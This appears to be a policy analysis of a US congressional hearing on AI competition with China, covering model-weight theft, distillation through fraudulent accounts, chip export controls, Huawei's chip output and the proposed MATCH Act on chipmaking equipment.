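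Mahmood considers model weights the more acute weakness. A thief who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it and can use it immediately. Mahmood wrote that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models, but he described no confirmed theft.

China's steady lag is some evidence against frequent theft. If Chinese companies regularly obtained the latest American weights, they could release equally good models within weeks. But intelligence agencies might use stolen models secretly, and outsiders would have little chance of knowing.

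About 38% of the leading AI researchers in the United States come from China. Mahmood used this figure to show how exposed American labs are, because Beijing can pressure its citizens abroad. Carson used it to argue that the United States needs immigrants. He added that immigrants had founded or co-founded nearly two-thirds of the top American AI companies.

Carson argued more broadly that the United States can also lose its lead through its own policies. Besides the visa fees and research cuts, he listed bans on immigration from dozens of countries and raids that frighten students. China, meanwhile, raises its science spending by nearly 10% a year. He warned that such self-inflicted damage would give China its easiest victory.

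Lohn, who works on AI and computer security at CSET, agrees that American policies have driven away foreign researchers and helped China recruit them. Background checks and limits on access to sensitive files would reduce the risk from spies, but keeping Chinese researchers out altogether would also deprive American labs of many of their best people.

### Khanna's question about distillation

Khanna asked the witnesses whether distillation was the most significant way China would illicitly acquire advanced AI. None of them simply agreed. Chan called it "certainly a major issue" but thought access to compute was "up there". Mahmood brought up model weights, which he said the United States could not protect if Beijing decided to steal them.

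Alperovitch said leading AI researchers had consistently attributed China's rapid progress to distillation and to access to American compute, including the leading chips that Chinese companies use for the training that follows distillation. His written statement took a stronger position, giving compute as the only reason.

Distilling a model takes a very large number of questions and answers. American companies forbid customers to build competing models this way, so developers who do so use false accounts to hide their identity. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns.

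Mahmood claims that Chinese AI development is "largely founded on" distillation. His evidence is the steady gap between American and Chinese models. He thinks copying would keep Chinese models a constant few months behind, whereas independent research would produce an uneven pattern. But other causes could also produce a steady gap. Training a model of a given quality takes less compute every month as methods improve, so a developer with less compute can reach each level a while after the leader. Chinese labs can also read published American research. Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

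Distillation probably could not replace ordinary training, because it involves too little data. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), they would total 32 billion tokens, while leading models train on trillions. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, which leaves only about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. These are just the exchanges that one company detected, and a worked solution from a strong model is far more useful for training than an average web page. Still, the distilled answers look like a valuable addition to a model that a Chinese company has already trained at great expense on its own chips.

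Chan reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argued that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese labs have made real innovations that American researchers recognise. DeepSeek, for example, found a way to handle long texts with less computing power and memory, and the Chinese company Z.ai then adopted it.

A company needs chips to train on stolen answers, so chip controls limit what it can do with the results of distillation. The controls probably also encourage distillation, because a company with plenty of chips would have less need of the answers.

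Smuggling a controlled chip is a crime, but Lohn wrote that it was uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation. Senators had introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April to clarify the offence.

### Chan's case for limited controls

Chan would keep the controls because he thinks the United States must deny its technology to the Chinese military and stay ahead in frontier models. At the hearing he said the question was how to use the time the controls had gained. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which lobbies for American manufacturers, published these remarks and reported that one witness compared the controls to plugging the holes in a sinking sailboat with your fingers.

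He mainly argued that China is running several races at once, and that frontier models are only one of them. Beijing also wants to use AI throughout the economy, from factories to hospitals.

The first of these other races is for efficiency. Many Chinese models use only part of their network for each token, which reduces the computing needed for an answer. Alibaba and Moonshot also store the numbers in their models in just four bits each to save memory. Chinese labs put more effort into efficiency because they have to, but American labs use the same methods, so efficiency does not close the gap by itself.

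China is also trying to get more people to use its models. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and adapt them. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Lohn likewise describes China as competing for reach while American companies compete for capability.

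The hearing hardly discussed how this strategy gets around the chip shortage. When a company in Japan or California runs Qwen on its own servers, that company supplies the chips, so Alibaba needs enough compute to train the model but not to serve all its users. But Alibaba earns little from these users, and American companies make far more money from their models.

Robotics is the third area. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and China can draw on its existing suppliers of batteries, sensors and motors. Chip controls barely affect this industry. The committee complained that the controls cover only the most advanced data-centre chips and not the ones behind China's rapid progress in robotics.

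Chan therefore wanted most of the American effort to go elsewhere. He recommended faster permits for power plants and grid connections, support for open American models, and more computing for university researchers. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and he considered electricity a growing bottleneck for American data centres. He also suggested that the two countries develop common safety rules for AI, but admitted that the lack of trust would make this difficult.

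This is consistent with what Alperovitch said a chip can do, but the two disagree about what winning means. Robots and downloads are secondary if the most capable model gives its owner a decisive advantage, while a seven-month lead matters much less if the benefits come mainly from using good-enough AI everywhere.

### Have the controls helped China's chip industry?

Chan's strongest objection to the controls is that they may backfire. Beijing set out to become a leader in chips as early as 2014, but he argues that American restrictions turned this ambition into an urgent national programme. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025, according to the research firm IDC, Chinese chips made up 41% of the market, and Huawei sold about half of those.

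The 41% figure overstates the progress of Chinese factories. Nvidia's share fell partly because Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and Beijing later discouraged purchases, so Chinese chips faced less competition. Many of the chips counted as Chinese also contained foreign parts. Epoch AI notes in a study of Huawei's production that the company's leading processor of 2025 used silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

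Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. In his opening statement, Moolenaar said this "amounts to less than one week of quality-adjusted U.S. AI chip production". He gave no source, but readers can check the claim against Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI counts each 950PR as equivalent to about half an H100, and puts Huawei's total 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million.

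| Huawei chips | H100-equivalents | Time Nvidia needs to match them |
|---|---|---|
| 750,000 Ascend 950PRs | About 375,000 | 6 days |
| Huawei's whole output for 2026 | 880,000 | 14 days |

Moolenaar's claim holds, but it depends on several choices. The calculation takes "quality-adjusted" to mean peak arithmetic speed, though using memory speed gives a similar answer of about six days. It spreads Nvidia's output evenly over 2026, though April production was probably below the year's average. It leaves out Huawei's other chips and those of Chinese rivals such as Cambricon. Adding Huawei's other chips would raise the figure to two weeks. "U.S. production" means chips that American companies design, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

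Getting 375,000 H100-equivalents would make a real difference to Chinese companies, since that is nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled in during 2025. A comparison with American output is a poor measure of their usefulness to China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Huawei's production would probably not meet demand and that the chip's price had risen by about 20%.

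McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. He calculates that even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, the percentage of Nvidia's computing output it could match would fall from 5% to 4% and then 2%. He attributes this to how quickly Nvidia's chips are improving. Epoch AI's independent estimate for 2026 is just under 4%.

High-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than Nvidia's output in 2026.

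Chan and McGuire can both be right, because they measure different things. Chan expects China to make enough chips to sustain its AI industry, while McGuire shows that it will fall further behind Nvidia. The evidence for the next few years favours McGuire's conclusion that the controls still work. Chan's warning is about the longer term, and Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 is roughly fifteen times Huawei's 2026 output.

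How useful those chips are may depend on software. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's processors but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek later gave Huawei early access to prepare for its V4 model, did not offer the same to Nvidia or AMD, and runs its own service on Huawei's chips. This is the closed Chinese system that Chan warned about, although so far it works much better for answering users than for training.

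### Chipmaking tools and the MATCH Act

China also buys the machines it needs to make replacements for American chips. Alperovitch told the committee that controls on finished chips "mean little" if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan keep selling these machines. The obvious reply to Chan is therefore that if controls push China to build its own chips, Washington can try to make that harder too.

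The committee found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on chipmaking machines and services from major foreign suppliers, including Applied Materials, ASML and Tokyo Electron. That figure covers tools for ordinary chips in cars and appliances as well as for AI processors. Alperovitch instead used trade data, which show China's imports of chipmaking equipment rising from $10.7 billion in 2016 to a record $51.1 billion in 2025.

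The American share of those imports fell from 23% to 9% over the same period, even though American sales grew from about $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion. The United States therefore cannot cut off the supply alone. It needs help from the Netherlands in particular, because the Dutch company ASML makes the most important machines.

These are lithography machines, which use light to print a chip's pattern onto silicon. The newest kind uses extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, and can print the finest details. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light, or DUV, and China has bought many of them. Its share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

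A factory can make fairly advanced chips on a DUV machine by printing each layer in several steps, though this takes longer and ruins more chips. TSMC did this in 2019, and Alperovitch argued that nobody should have been surprised when Huawei did too. Chinese factories have still not produced the next generation, 5-nanometre chips, at scale. The committee takes this as proof that a ban on a whole country can succeed.

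The MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) would extend that approach to other essential tools. The United States would first ask its allies to adopt the same restrictions. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) says the allies would have 150 days to do so, and that the bill covers immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type. If the allies refused, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American parts or technology.

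The bill would also restrict the servicing of machines already in China. This could have a quicker effect than a ban on new sales, because lithography machines need constant repairs, spare parts and software updates. However, the committee cites a report that Chinese factories have upgraded older ASML machines without ASML's help, using second-hand parts and outside engineers.

The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's objection resembles Chan's. The company argues that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese machines, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the committee notes that Chinese toolmakers' share of the equipment used in China rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, after Beijing pushed factories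 to buy from them.

That increase weakens ASML's argument because it came before the MATCH Act. Beijing wants to replace foreign machines whether or not Washington bans them. A ban would add to the pressure to replace them, but would also take away the machines that Chinese factories depend on in the meantime. Chan reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, and that commercial use is probably years away. A ban would therefore slow China most if it came soon.

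The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December 2026. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 25 November, 凤凰网 reported a plan to attach the MATCH Act to that bill, but lawmakers were still negotiating the text and the outcome was uncertain. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to the plan.

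European governments object that the US would be setting their export policy. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, expressed serious concerns. Chinese state media have covered these complaints prominently. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash* (2026) presents the bill as "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's usual term for American laws that reach into other countries. Beijing has also responded with industrial policy. Its latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, especially in semiconductors.
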